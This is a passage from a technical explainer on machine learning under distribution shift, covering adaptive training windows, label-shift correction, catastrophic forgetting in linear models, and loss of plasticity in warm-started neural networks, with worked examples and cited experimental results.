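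The full guarantee needs a larger allowance, about 1.5 at r = 256 for 95% confidence with the other constants set to one. No two error rates can differ by that much, so the algorithm would continue to 512 examples, most of which have the old label, and predict 1. The proven version can therefore be too slow to react on short streams.

The algorithm doesn't need Δ because its stopping rule compares the disagreement it observes with the amount chance would produce. The proof considers two ways of missing the best window. If the algorithm stops too early, the disagreement it found implies substantial drift in any longer window, including the best one. If it continues too long, every doubling has passed the test, so the added drift is small compared with the reduction in statistical error. In both cases, its error bound is within a constant factor of the best window's.

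If the distribution never changes, the adaptive algorithm keeps at least half of all the data and does almost as well as ordinary training. It can also use old data when changes cancel out. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a stream whose labels keep switching back and forth in two tiny intervals. Every step changes the distribution by Δ, but no past distribution differs from the current one by more than Δ. A window based on Δ alone would discard most of the history, while the algorithm can use all of it.

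The test can't distinguish drift that makes old labels wrong from drift that only brings new inputs. Streams A and B have the same sequence of labels, but in stream A the later label belongs to a new input. The algorithm again stops at 256 examples, although all the older examples are still correct and discarding them has no benefit. A single recent window is also poorly suited to recurring drift, because it can't include last winter's data without also including last summer's.

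Applying the method to neural networks is difficult because step 2 requires the best rule in the class, and network training doesn't guarantee finding it. An approximation with a known error factor would be enough, but the guarantee would be weaker. The theory also assumes independent examples, which rules out streams like the landmark photographs, where the same place appears several times in a row.

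Later methods avoid some of these restrictions. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a pool of models trained on stretches of different lengths, so that at least one has been trained on enough data since the latest change. The number of models grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use adaptive windows to choose between trained models. They estimate the difference between two models' current error rates from recent data and run a knockout tournament among the candidates. The method needs only the models' losses, so the candidates can be any kind of network.

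A learner can also give old data less weight instead of dropping it. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a weighting method that ranges from pooling all the data, through weights that decline exponentially with age, to using only the latest data.

### Regret against a changing comparison

The window bounds apply to a single moment. Over a whole stream, theorists measure regret, and under drift they let the comparison model change as well:

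dynamic regret = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t)

Here u_t is the best model for the distribution at step t. As on stream B, regret against one fixed model can be low just because every fixed model does badly. In the moving-threshold example, the best fixed threshold in hindsight is wrong 12.5% of the time on average, while one that moves with the true threshold makes no mistakes.

No learner can guarantee low dynamic regret on every stream. Crammer and colleagues give the example of a linear boundary that moves in a random direction at each step, while an adversary places every input right beside it. Any learner is then wrong half the time. They rule this out by assuming that the probability of an input falling where two consecutive rules disagree is at most λ. Within that limit, the distribution of inputs can change completely from step to step.

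Their learner restarts an ordinary online algorithm every m examples. If the class has N rules, learning afresh in each block adds about √(ln N / m) to the regret per example, and movement of the target during the block adds at most about mλ/2. This is the same trade-off as before, and the best m gives an average regret of order (λ ln N)^(1/3). A large jump in the target causes at most one block of mistakes, so occasional jumps don't change the rate. The average doesn't fall to zero on longer streams, because the target can always move again after the learner has found it.

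### Correcting for label shift without retraining

When only the class frequencies change, an offline classifier can be corrected online and every old example stays useful. If each class still produces the same inputs as it did during training, Bayes' rule gives

P_t(y | x) ∝ P_0(y | x) · P_t(y) / P_0(y)

where P_0 is the distribution at training time. With two classes, this means multiplying the predicted odds by the change in class odds.

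Suppose a spam filter learned from mail that was 10% spam, and it gives a new email a spam probability of 0.30, or odds of 3:7. Spam has since risen to 50% of mail, so the overall odds of spam have increased ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. Multiplying the email's odds by nine gives 27:7, a probability of about 0.79. If the filter blocks anything above 0.5, this correction is equivalent to lowering the cutoff to 0.1 on the original scale. The model's weights don't change, so nothing it learned is lost. The original probabilities must be accurate, however. For example, about 30% of the emails rated 0.30 must have been spam at the time of training.

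The correction needs the current share of spam, which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate from unlabeled data. They use the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it assigns each class to examples of each true class. Suppose the filter flags 80% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. If s is the share of spam, then

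share flagged = 0.80 · s + 0.05 · (1 − s)

If the filter flags 42.5% of today's mail, s is 0.5. The classifier can be quite inaccurate as long as the matrix is invertible, which here only requires the two flagging rates to differ.

A single email gives a useless estimate of s, either 127% or −7%. An average over 100 emails has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and over 10,000 emails about 0.7 points. But a longer average also includes older mail, so the choice of window length matters again, this time for estimating a few class frequencies instead of training a whole classifier.

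In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues tested windows of several lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They alternated between mostly dogs and mostly cats with a period of 1,000 images. The uncorrected classifier had an error rate of 11.6%. A correction based on the last 100 images reduced it to 8.9%, but one based on the last 1,000 reduced it only to 11.2%. On a real stream of computer-science papers sorted by subject, the 100-example window raised the error rate from 27.2% to 30.1%. Their preferred method, which adjusts the correction slightly after each unlabeled example, had an error rate of 25.5%.

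Wu and colleagues proved that this method's average regret against the best fixed correction falls as 1/√T over T steps, assuming a suitably shaped loss. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that their method's dynamic regret, which is measured against the best model at each step, is of order V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V_T is the total change in the class frequencies over the stream. The method doesn't need V_T as an input. It updates the model itself, and the guarantee requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover training all the layers of a neural network.

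Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, removed that restriction by correcting only the classifier's output. Their method tracks the class frequencies by averaging over periods when they change little, and it works with any classifier that gives probabilities. It achieves the same rate, and they proved that no method can do better in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

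Dividing the bound by T gives (V_T/T)^(1/3) per step. If spam rises once from 10% to 50% of mail, V_T is 0.8, because the share of spam rises by 0.4 and the share of legitimate mail falls by 0.4. With constants set to one, the bound per step is then about 0.09 over 1,000 steps and 0.009 over a million. If the share of spam switches between those two levels every 1,000 steps, the bound per step stays at about 0.09 however long the stream runs.

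Baby and colleagues' experiments show that a good estimate of the class frequencies can greatly reduce error. In one simulation on CIFAR-10, with ten unlabeled images per step, the uncorrected classifier had an error rate of 16%. Their method reduced it to 10%, and a correction using the true class frequencies reduced it to 5.4%.

### When the correction fails

*Dive into Deep Learning* lists three conditions for the correction: the classifier must be reasonably accurate, no new classes can appear, and the inputs within each class must stay the same. It calls the last condition the strongest.

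Spammers break this assumption whenever they reword their messages. Suppose half of all mail is still spam, but the filter now flags only 40% of it instead of 80%. The filter then flags 22.5% of all mail, so the equation above gives a spam share of 23%. The correction makes the filter too lenient when it is already missing more spam. Without labels, we can't detect the error from the amount of flagged mail, because a true fall in spam to 23% would produce the same number.

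Differences in equipment can also break the condition. Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of clinics whose MRI machines produce images of different brightness and resolution. They assume instead that some transformation of the images makes each class look the same everywhere. To look for this transformation, their method keeps training the network's internal features on unlabeled images, for example by having the network predict how far an image has been rotated. It then refits the last layer to the stored training data and applies a label-shift correction.

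In a CIFAR-10 test where only the class frequencies changed, adding these feature updates to Baby and colleagues' method once every 100 steps reduced the error rate from 12.0% to 7.5%. Updating at every step took 285 minutes instead of about four, and the error rate fell only to 11.2% because updates from ten images at a time were too noisy. The feature updates also helped on test images with added noise, artificial fog or pixelation, although there is no guarantee that a suitable transformation exists or that training will find it.

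## Why the order of updates changes what a classifier learns

Each gradient step in training a neural network moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss on the current example. The same weights produce the network's predictions on old examples, so training on a new example can make it forget old ones.

### Two similar examples with different labels

A linear model is enough to show the effect. It turns an input x into a list of features φ(x) and predicts f(x) = w · φ(x), where w is the list of weights. The sign of f(x) gives the class. One gradient step on the squared error for a new example (x′, y), with learning rate η, adds η · (y − f(x′)) · φ(x′) to the weights. The prediction on any other input x therefore changes by

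η · (y − f(x′)) · k(x, x′)

where k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) measures how similar the two inputs are. Researchers call k a kernel. An old prediction changes a lot if the model was badly wrong about the new example and the two inputs are similar. If their similarity is zero, it doesn't change at all.

Suppose a stream has two examples, whose inputs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 1 to themselves. The first has target +1 and the second −1. The learning rate is 1, and the model starts by predicting 0 for every input.

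| | Prediction on example 1 (target +1) | Prediction on example 2 (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the step on example 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| After the step on example 2 | −0.44 | −1 |
| Offline fit to both | 1 | −1 |

The first step also raises the prediction on example 2 to 0.8, so the second step corrects an error of 1.8 instead of 1. That changes the prediction on example 1 by −1.8 × 0.8 = −1.44. The model now misclassifies example 1, which it fitted perfectly one step earlier, although no label has changed and offline training fits both examples.

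Reversing only the order of the examples makes the model misclassify example 2 instead of example 1. The prediction ends at 1 on example 1 and at 0.44 on example 2.

With a smaller learning rate, the model avoids the mistake but learns very little in one pass. At a rate of 0.2, both predictions are on the correct side of zero but close to it, at 0.014 and −0.072.

### Online training as offline training on altered targets

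Li and Hiratani (2026), in *Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning*, worked out what this interference does over a whole stream. They compared one online pass of gradient steps, starting from zero, with offline kernel regression, which fits all n examples together and penalizes large weights with strength γ. The two predictors are

offline: f(x) = Y (γI + K)⁻¹ k(x)

online: f(x) = Y (I/η + Kᵁ)⁻¹ k(x)

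Y is the row of targets in order of arrival, k(x) is the column of similarities between x and the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. K is the n × n matrix of similarities between all pairs of training inputs. Kᵁ is the triangular matrix containing only the entries of K above the diagonal, which compare each example with the ones that came before it.

Both formulas give a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. In offline training, each example's coefficient depends on all the other examples. In online training, the coefficient is fixed when the example arrives, at η times the model's error on it, so it depends on earlier examples but not later ones. In the two-example stream, the online coefficients are 1 and −1.8, while the offline ones approach 5 and −5 as γ goes to zero.

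Because the formulas have the same form, Li and Hiratani could rewrite the online predictor as an offline one trained on different targets:

Yᵉ = Y (I/η + Kᵁ)⁻¹ (γI + K)

Offline regression on Yᵉ gives exactly the same function as online regression on the true targets Y. The difference between Yᵉ and Y is called the implicit target shift. When γ is close to zero, offline regression fits its targets exactly, so the altered targets Yᵉ are the online model's final predictions. In the two-example stream these are −0.44 and −1, so online training produces the same model that offline training would if the first example had been mislabeled.

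The altered targets also follow a one-step rule. When example n + 1 arrives and the model's error on it is e = f(xₙ₊₁) − yₙ₊₁, the altered target of each earlier example i changes by

−η · e · k(xₙ₊₁, xᵢ)

The new example gets the altered target yₙ₊₁ − (η(γ + k(xₙ₊₁, xₙ₊₁)) − 1) · e, which equals its true target if η = 1/(γ + k(xₙ₊₁, xₙ₊₁)). We can use the rule to trace which new examples distorted which old ones.

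### Correcting the targets

Running the calculation backwards gives a set of targets that lead online training to the offline solution:

Yᶜ = Y (γI + K)⁻¹ (I/η + Kᵁ)

For the two-example stream, with γ close to zero, the corrected targets are +5 and then −1. The first step takes the predictions for the two examples to 5 and 4. The second step lowers the second prediction from 4 to −1, which also lowers the first from 5 to 1, so the first target overshoots by exactly the amount that the second step takes away.

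However, the first target depends on the second example. If the second label had been +1, the right first target would have been about 0.56 instead of 5. A learner that has seen only the first example can't know which to use, so the exact correction requires the whole stream in advance, as a hindsight model does.

Li and Hiratani's causal version sets the targets block by block as examples arrive, using only the past and the current block. Its simplest form uses blocks of one example and no extra stabilizing term, and moves the prediction on each new input to what an offline model trained on all the examples so far would predict. With γ = 1, the targets in the two-example stream become 0.5 and −0.17. The final predictions are 0.05 and −0.17, compared with 0.17 and −0.17 offline, so both examples are classified correctly. With γ near zero, this simplest form would leave the labels unchanged,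 because the offline model would fit each new label exactly.

The causal version comes with a bound on its distance from the offline solution:

distance ≤ (1/√γ) · Σ (offline model's error on each block before training on it)

The corrected model therefore stays close to a retrained one if retraining after every block would have predicted the next block well. Each poorly predicted block adds to the sum, so the guarantee is weak on streams with a lot of concept shift. For independent examples from a fixed distribution, under some further conditions, the expected squared distance between the two models shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

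The correction requires storing past examples and computing an offline solution from them, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. Anyone with the resources to do this could usually just use the offline model. Li and Hiratani suggest the correction for cases where changing the weights is the demanding part, such as on a small device that receives corrected targets from a server.

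The method was tested on 1,024 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. With the digits in random order, the exact correction eventually matched offline accuracy but was unstable along the way, while the causal version stayed close to offline accuracy throughout. When all the zeros came first, followed by all the ones, and so on, ordinary online training learned poorly, but the causal version still came close to the offline result.

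### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

A learner may also receive data in large batches, or "tasks", and train on each until the model fits it before moving to the next. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko et al., 2022) analyzes this for linear models with more weights than any one task can determine. The analysis assumes that a single weight vector fits every task, which rules out concept shift. Since the error on each task is zero right after training on it, forgetting is the current model's average squared error on all the tasks so far.

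Many weight vectors fit any one task, and gradient descent ends at the one nearest to where it started. Training on a task therefore projects the weights onto that task's set of solutions. The offline solution belongs to every one of these sets, so a projection cannot move the weights farther from it. However, the error on an old task can still rise. In the two-example stream, the squared distance to the offline solution falls from 10 to 9 and then to 5.76, while the prediction on example 1 changes from right to wrong.

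With two tasks, forgetting is zero for every choice of labels only if the directions their inputs span are either shared or perpendicular. For tasks with one example each and an angle θ between their feature vectors, the worst-case forgetting after one pass is proportional to cos²θ · (1 − cos²θ), which is largest at 45 degrees. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) had concluded in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* that forgetting increases as tasks become more aligned. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound in that paper.

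How similarity affects forgetting also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Evron and colleagues limit the length of the offline weight vector. If the labels stay at +1 and −1 instead, as in the two-example stream, forgetting keeps growing as the inputs get closer, because separating them takes a longer weight vector. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) measured similarity in its experiments by the number of shared classes and found more forgetting when the later task was less similar. "Similar" means something different in each case, so I don't expect one rule to cover them all.

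In a single pass over many tasks, forgetting can be almost total. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences of k tasks in which forgetting, measured on a scale with a maximum of 1, is within order 1/√k of 1. Neighboring tasks in these sequences are similar, so each one moves the weights only slightly and the model stays far from the offline solution. Most of the early tasks also have solution sets nearly perpendicular to that of the last task. Gradual change is therefore easy to handle when only current accuracy matters, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on past data.

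### Repeated and random orders

Repeating the same examples reduces forgetting. In the two-example stream, the prediction on example 1 is −0.44 after one pass, 0.08 after two and 0.41 after three. Each further pass removes 36% of the remaining error. Evron and colleagues proved that when T tasks repeat in a cycle, forgetting after k steps is at most T²/√k, and that for some collections of tasks it is at least about T²/(65k).

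When each task is drawn at random, their bound on expected forgetting no longer depends on T. It is of order d/k, where d is the number of weights, so it is little help for a model with millions of weights. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of order k^(−1/4) that doesn't depend on d. It also proves that when a long list of different tasks arrives in random order, forgetting tends to zero even if the learner trains on each task only once.

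Random order helps because the next task comes from the same pool as the past ones. Expected forgetting is at most about twice the expected error on a randomly chosen task, plus a small term that shrinks as 1/k. A model that does well on new tasks must therefore also do well on old ones. When the data drift, new examples no longer come from the same pool, so a model can do well on the next example and badly on past data, as the landmark classifier did.

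The best known bound on forgetting after k tasks improved quickly in 2026. Training on one task at a time is equivalent to a method for solving linear equations that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes how Gemini Deep Think and ChatGPT Pro proved an error rate of order 1/k for the randomized version of this method, which implies the same rate for forgetting. Reducing forgetting tenfold takes ten times as many tasks under this bound, whereas it could take 10,000 times as many under the earlier k^(−1/4) bound. No continual learning method can improve on order 1/k in the worst case, according to *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025).

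*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) extended the result to linear classification, with a bound of order (log k)²/k. The bound requires that one linear classifier can separate the classes in every task. It limits the squared distance between the final weights and each old task's set of solutions, so it doesn't translate directly into an error rate.

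Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, explain why a fixed cycle is faster than a random order when the equations are only weakly correlated.

These results help explain why offline training avoids most forgetting even though it usually consists of gradient steps, like online training. Offline training shuffles the data and goes through them repeatedly. An online learner can't shuffle examples that haven't arrived, and it can revisit only the ones it has stored.

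### How far the theory applies to neural networks

The formula for one gradient step also holds for a neural network if the step is very small. The similarity k(x, x′) is then the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on x and x′ with respect to the weights, and is called the neural tangent kernel. In very wide networks with a suitable scaling, the weights move so little during training that the kernel stays almost constant. In this "lazy" training, the network behaves like kernel regression. In "rich" training, the network's internal features change, and so do the similarities.

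Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, varied a network's training between these two extremes. They showed that for two tasks and squared loss, the rate of forgetting at any moment is

−Σ (error on old example) · (current similarity) · (error on new example)

where each error is the target minus the prediction and the sum runs over all pairs of old and new examples. The mechanism is therefore the same in rich training, but the similarities are no longer known in advance. A fixed kernel also leaves out loss of plasticity, because earlier training can't change the features available for new data.

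On Split CIFAR-10, which divides the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into successive tasks, forgetting was low in lazy training, where a network's features barely change, and rose sharply once the features began to change substantially. Graldi and colleagues suspect that their learning rates made the rise sharper. Purely lazy networks learned each task less well, so networks with a small amount of feature learning had the best average accuracy. Making the network wider reduced forgetting only when it also made training lazier. When tasks were very similar, more feature learning could reduce forgetting, apparently because later tasks could reuse the features from the first.

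Li and Hiratani applied their causal correction to ordinary networks by recalculating the kernel during training, with no guarantee that it would work. On their version of Split CIFAR-10, they trained a small network with one pass through five two-class tasks of 6,000 images each. On CORe50, whose images of 50 objects arrive in nine groups, they trained only the last two layers, on top of a fixed pretrained network, with ten passes through each group. The table gives final test accuracy when the correction and replay methods could store 10% of the training examples.

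| Method | Split CIFAR-10 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | 57.2% | 13.6% |
| Target correction | 64.6% | 22.5% |
| Replay with true labels | 69.5% | 28.3% |
| Replay with the network's earlier outputs | 66.6% | 12.0% |
| Replay with corrected targets | 67.6% | 32.0% |

Target correction was clearly better than ordinary training, but replaying the same number of stored examples with their true labels was better still, though replay needed twice as many weight updates. Combining target correction with replay gave the highest accuracy on CORe50, but its lead over replay alone was only about two standard errors over five runs, and there was no such lead on CIFAR-10.

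When the CIFAR-10 images arrived in random order, the correction did not clearly improve results in a single pass, as expected if it mainly repairs damage from the order of the data. Li and Hiratani present the method as a proof of principle and don't recommend it as a replacement for existing continual learning methods. They also point out that matching an offline model exactly means inheriting any poor choice of γ and losing the random variation in gradient steps that can help networks generalize.

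## Experiments on continuing from an old model instead of starting afresh

A learner that keeps every example and trains on all of them repeatedly avoids most forgetting. When new data arrive, the way to do this with the least computation seems to be a warm start, continuing from the previous model's weights and training on the old and new data together. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the starting weights hardly matter, because its loss has no false minima where training could get stuck. But a neural network often ends up less accurate after a warm start than after training from fresh random weights, even on the same data.

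Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split a dataset at random into two halves. They trained a classifier on one half until it converged, then on the full dataset, and compared it with a classifier trained from fresh weights on the full dataset. Both halves come from the same distribution and no example is thrown away, so neither drift nor lost data can explain a difference between the two classifiers.

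The table shows accuracy on held-out images. All the models used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image network, CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers.

| Model and dataset | Half the data | All data, warm start | All data, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
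| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 31.5% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 67.5% | 69.4% | 76.7% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 31.8% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

The warm-started networks improved with the new data, but less than networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, adding the second half of the data raised test accuracy by 7.5 points for a ResNet trained from scratch and 3.9 points for a warm-started one. On CIFAR-100, the warm-started ResNet gained only about a third as much as the one trained from scratch. The gap doesn't appear in training accuracy, because both ResNets fit their training images almost perfectly.

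Even a few passes through the first half reduced the final accuracy, and the gap was larger when the first portion of data was smaller. Ash and Adams also ran a version in which CIFAR-10 images arrived in random order, 1,000 at a time. After each batch they trained two ResNets on all the images so far, one from scratch and the other from its previous weights. The warm-started network took far less time to train, but its accuracy fell further behind as the data accumulated. They got a similar result with a different kind of network on movie reviews.

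A retrained model can therefore beat a continually updated one even on a stream with no drift and unlimited storage.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams first checked whether better training settings would remove the gap. They tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates, and varied them between the rounds of training. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, so the warm start saved no time. Their final weights also had little correlation with the weights they started from, which suggests that later training had mostly erased the effect of the first round.

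Regularization, which discourages overly complicated solutions, didn't remove the gap either. With plain gradient descent, the strongest penalty on large weights raised accuracy to 63.9% for warm starts and 72.7% for fresh starts. Penalizing confident predictions and training on adversarially altered images also left fresh starts ahead.

Ash and Adams then measured the gradients. A warm-started network already fits the old images, so they produce small gradients, while the new images produce much larger ones. The early updates therefore depend mostly on the new half of the data, whereas a fresh network learns from both halves equally. To restore the balance, they proposed changing every weight θ before each new round of training:

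θ ← λθ + p

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number drawn separately for each weight. They called this method "shrink and perturb". Setting λ = 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, while setting λ = 0 leaves only the noise, which amounts to a fresh start.

Shrinking a network's weights makes it less confident without necessarily changing its predictions. Suppose a three-layer network has no bias terms and uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying all its weights by 0.6 multiplies its outputs by 0.6³, or 0.216. If the scores for two classes were 4 and 0, the probability of the first class would fall from 98% to 70%. The prediction would stay the same, but the error in the probability would be about 16 times larger, so an old image would again have a substantial effect on training.

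In the stream of 1,000-image batches, λ = 0.6 with a little noise gave the same accuracy as fresh starts and much shorter training times. Some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy and still trained faster than fresh starts. Shrinking only the last layer didn't work. In the two-halves experiment, adding noise without shrinking could nearly match the accuracy of fresh starts, but it was slow. One setting reached 54.4% in 165 minutes, while fresh starts averaged 55.2% in 34 minutes.

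### Fitting new data and generalizing from them

Researchers use "loss of plasticity" to mean either that a network can no longer fit new training data or that it fits the data well but does poorly on unseen examples. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether remedies for the first problem also improve accuracy on unseen examples.

The first round of training was deliberately bad. Each network trained on 10% of the images, with half of their labels replaced by random ones. It then trained on the complete dataset with correct labels. The table gives final accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for VGG-16, an older 16-layer design, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Augmentation means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images.

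| Method | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | Tiny ImageNet, training | Tiny ImageNet, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 99.8% | 83.5% | 98.4% | 43.9% |
| Warm start | 99.8% | 70.4% | 97.2% | 11.5% |
| Warm start, resetting inactive units | 99.8% | 68.2% | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Warm start, shrinking | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.1% | 22.9% |
| Warm start, augmentation | 99.3% | 84.0% | 96.3% | 22.7% |
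| Fresh start, augmentation | 99.4% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 46.3% |
| Warm start, shrinking, augmentation and weight penalty | 99.4% | 91.0% | 97.0% | 37.6% |

The warm-started VGG-16 could still fit nearly all of its training images, but it classified only about a quarter as many test images correctly as one trained from scratch. Four methods designed to keep networks trainable, including resetting inactive units, barely changed test accuracy or slightly reduced it. One of them raised training accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 99.7%, higher than that of the network trained from scratch, but left test accuracy at 11.8%.

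The random labels account for only part of the damage. In related runs with correct labels throughout, networks that started with 10% of Tiny ImageNet reached a test accuracy of 18%, compared with 43% for networks that had all the data in both rounds.

A remedy for warm starts also needs testing on fresh networks, because it may help them just as much. Augmentation took the warm-started ResNet to 84.0%, slightly above the plain fresh start, but a fresh network with augmentation reached 92.4%. The gap between warm and fresh starts still shrank, from 13.1 points to 8.4. By contrast, *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) reports that ordinary dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved a ResNet-18 by 10.9 points after a warm start and 10.1 after a fresh start, so it hardly changed the gap.

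Lee and colleagues' own remedy, Hare and Tortoise, keeps two copies of the network. The fast copy (the hare) trains normally. After every update, the slow copy (the tortoise) moves slightly toward it:

slow weights ← 0.999 · slow weights + 0.001 · fast weights

The slow copy is an average over roughly the last thousand updates, and it makes the predictions. Every ten passes through the data, the fast copy restarts from the slow copy's weights. This discards recent changes that haven't lasted, without the sudden loss of accuracy that a random reset can cause.

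In the warm-start test, where all methods used augmentation and a weight penalty, Hare and Tortoise did better than fresh networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did worse than shrink and perturb on Tiny ImageNet, where the first round of training had done the most damage. A likely reason is that averaging damaged weights doesn't repair them, so only a larger reset helps.

### Training on thousands of tasks

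A network can also lose the ability to learn at all if training continues for long enough. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested this with a long series of tasks of similar difficulty. Each task was to distinguish two of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained a small convolutional network for 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 others.

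The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it was about as accurate as a linear classifier or worse, depending on the learning rate. Forgetting can't explain this, because each test covered only the task the network had just learned. Both a weight penalty and shrink-and-perturb prevented the decline for at least 5,000 tasks.

Dohare and colleagues got the best results from their own method, continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing the least useful units. It adds four operations to ordinary gradient training:

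1. For each hidden unit, keep a running average of its usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Exclude recently replaced units, which need time to become useful.
3. At a very low rate, select the least useful of the remaining units in each layer.
4. Give each selected unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero.

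The new unit does not affect the network's predictions at first because its outgoing weights start at zero. Units are rarely replaced. In one experiment, about one unit in a layer of 512 was replaced every 200 updates.

Dohare and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-100 is closer to the choice between updating and retraining. They trained an 18-layer residual network on five classes, then added five more at a time, keeping all the old images. After each addition, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The updated network was better at first, presumably because it could reuse what it had learned. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 classes it was 5% less accurate. Shrink and perturb reduced this deficit, and continual backpropagation removed it, reaching 76.1% accuracy.

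The decline also shows up in next-example accuracy. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on up to 800 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels in a different random order, and showed them each image once per version. Accuracy rose over the first few versions and then fell steadily, though less in larger networks. Changing the pixel order only once per million images, instead of every 60,000, didn't prevent the decline. An online learner that adapts quickly for its first few hundred thousand examples may therefore adapt poorly later, and a short benchmark wouldn't reveal this.

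### Disagreement about the causes

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks as their accuracy fell, all of them plausible causes of the decline. First, more units became "dead", meaning that they output zero for every input and so stopped learning. In the MNIST experiment, up to a quarter of the units died at one learning rate. With Adam, up to about 60% died, and accuracy fell much further. Second, the average weight grew, which can slow training. Third, the units in each layer became more redundant, so the layer had fewer distinct features to build on.

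But the three changes don't fully explain loss of plasticity, because dropout increased it in the same experiment without making any of them noticeably worse. Lee and colleagues measured similar quantities after the first round of their warm-start tests, and none consistently predicted final test accuracy.

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) propose that warm-started networks generalize poorly because they stop changing their internal features. The paper compares this with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data, does badly on new examples for a long time and then suddenly starts to generalize. In its account, a grokking network eventually drops the features that let it memorize and learns ones that generalize. A warm-started network also has to replace old features, but its updates may be too small to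 do so.

They measure the size of updates relative to the size of the weights. Many networks have normalization layers that make their outputs nearly independent of the overall scale of the weights. In such a network, doubling every weight halves the gradient, and a step of a given length also changes the weights by half as much in relative terms. The effective learning rate for gradient descent is therefore

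effective learning rate = η / ‖θ‖²

where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. For Adam, which largely cancels the size of the gradient, it is η / ‖θ‖. If the weights grow during the first round, the network learns more slowly in the second, even at the same nominal rate.

Lyle and colleagues first tested this on a small network, built like a language model, that had to add pairs of numbers modulo 117. They trained it for hundreds of thousands of steps at a learning rate too low for grokking. Raising the rate to 0.01 after that still triggered grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

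They then pretrained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 before continuing on the whole dataset. When they kept the overall size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again for the second round, all three groups reached the same final accuracy. Raising the rate without controlling the weights left a gap. This is good evidence that low effective learning rates contribute to the problem. However, the second round was as long as the first, so the experiment doesn't show that a warm start with this remedy saves time. Ash and Adams had found that high learning rates could close the gap only by giving up the time saving.

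Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, focus on the shape of the weight matrices. A matrix that stretches its input 4 times in one direction and 0.1 times in another passes on little information about the second direction. Multiplying the matrix by 0.6 changes these factors to 2.4 and 0.06, but their ratio is still 40 to 1. FIRE instead replaces each weight matrix W with the closest matrix that has a factor of 1 in every direction, which is

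W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

They prove that matrices close to this form keep a layer's features from becoming redundant and limit how far units can differ in activity. In warm starts from 10% of the data, FIRE did better than shrink-and-perturb and the other remedies with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, it did worse than a rival method that uses the data to decide how much to shrink the weights.

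Continual backpropagation and other methods that reset individual units did poorly in these tests, including one where new classes arrived in stages. Continual backpropagation had removed the whole deficit in a similar experiment by Dohare and colleagues, but the networks and training settings differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They do fit Lee and colleagues' finding that keeping a network trainable isn't enough. Replacing inactive units should help when a network is running out of working ones, but a warm-started network that already fits its training data perfectly has a different problem.

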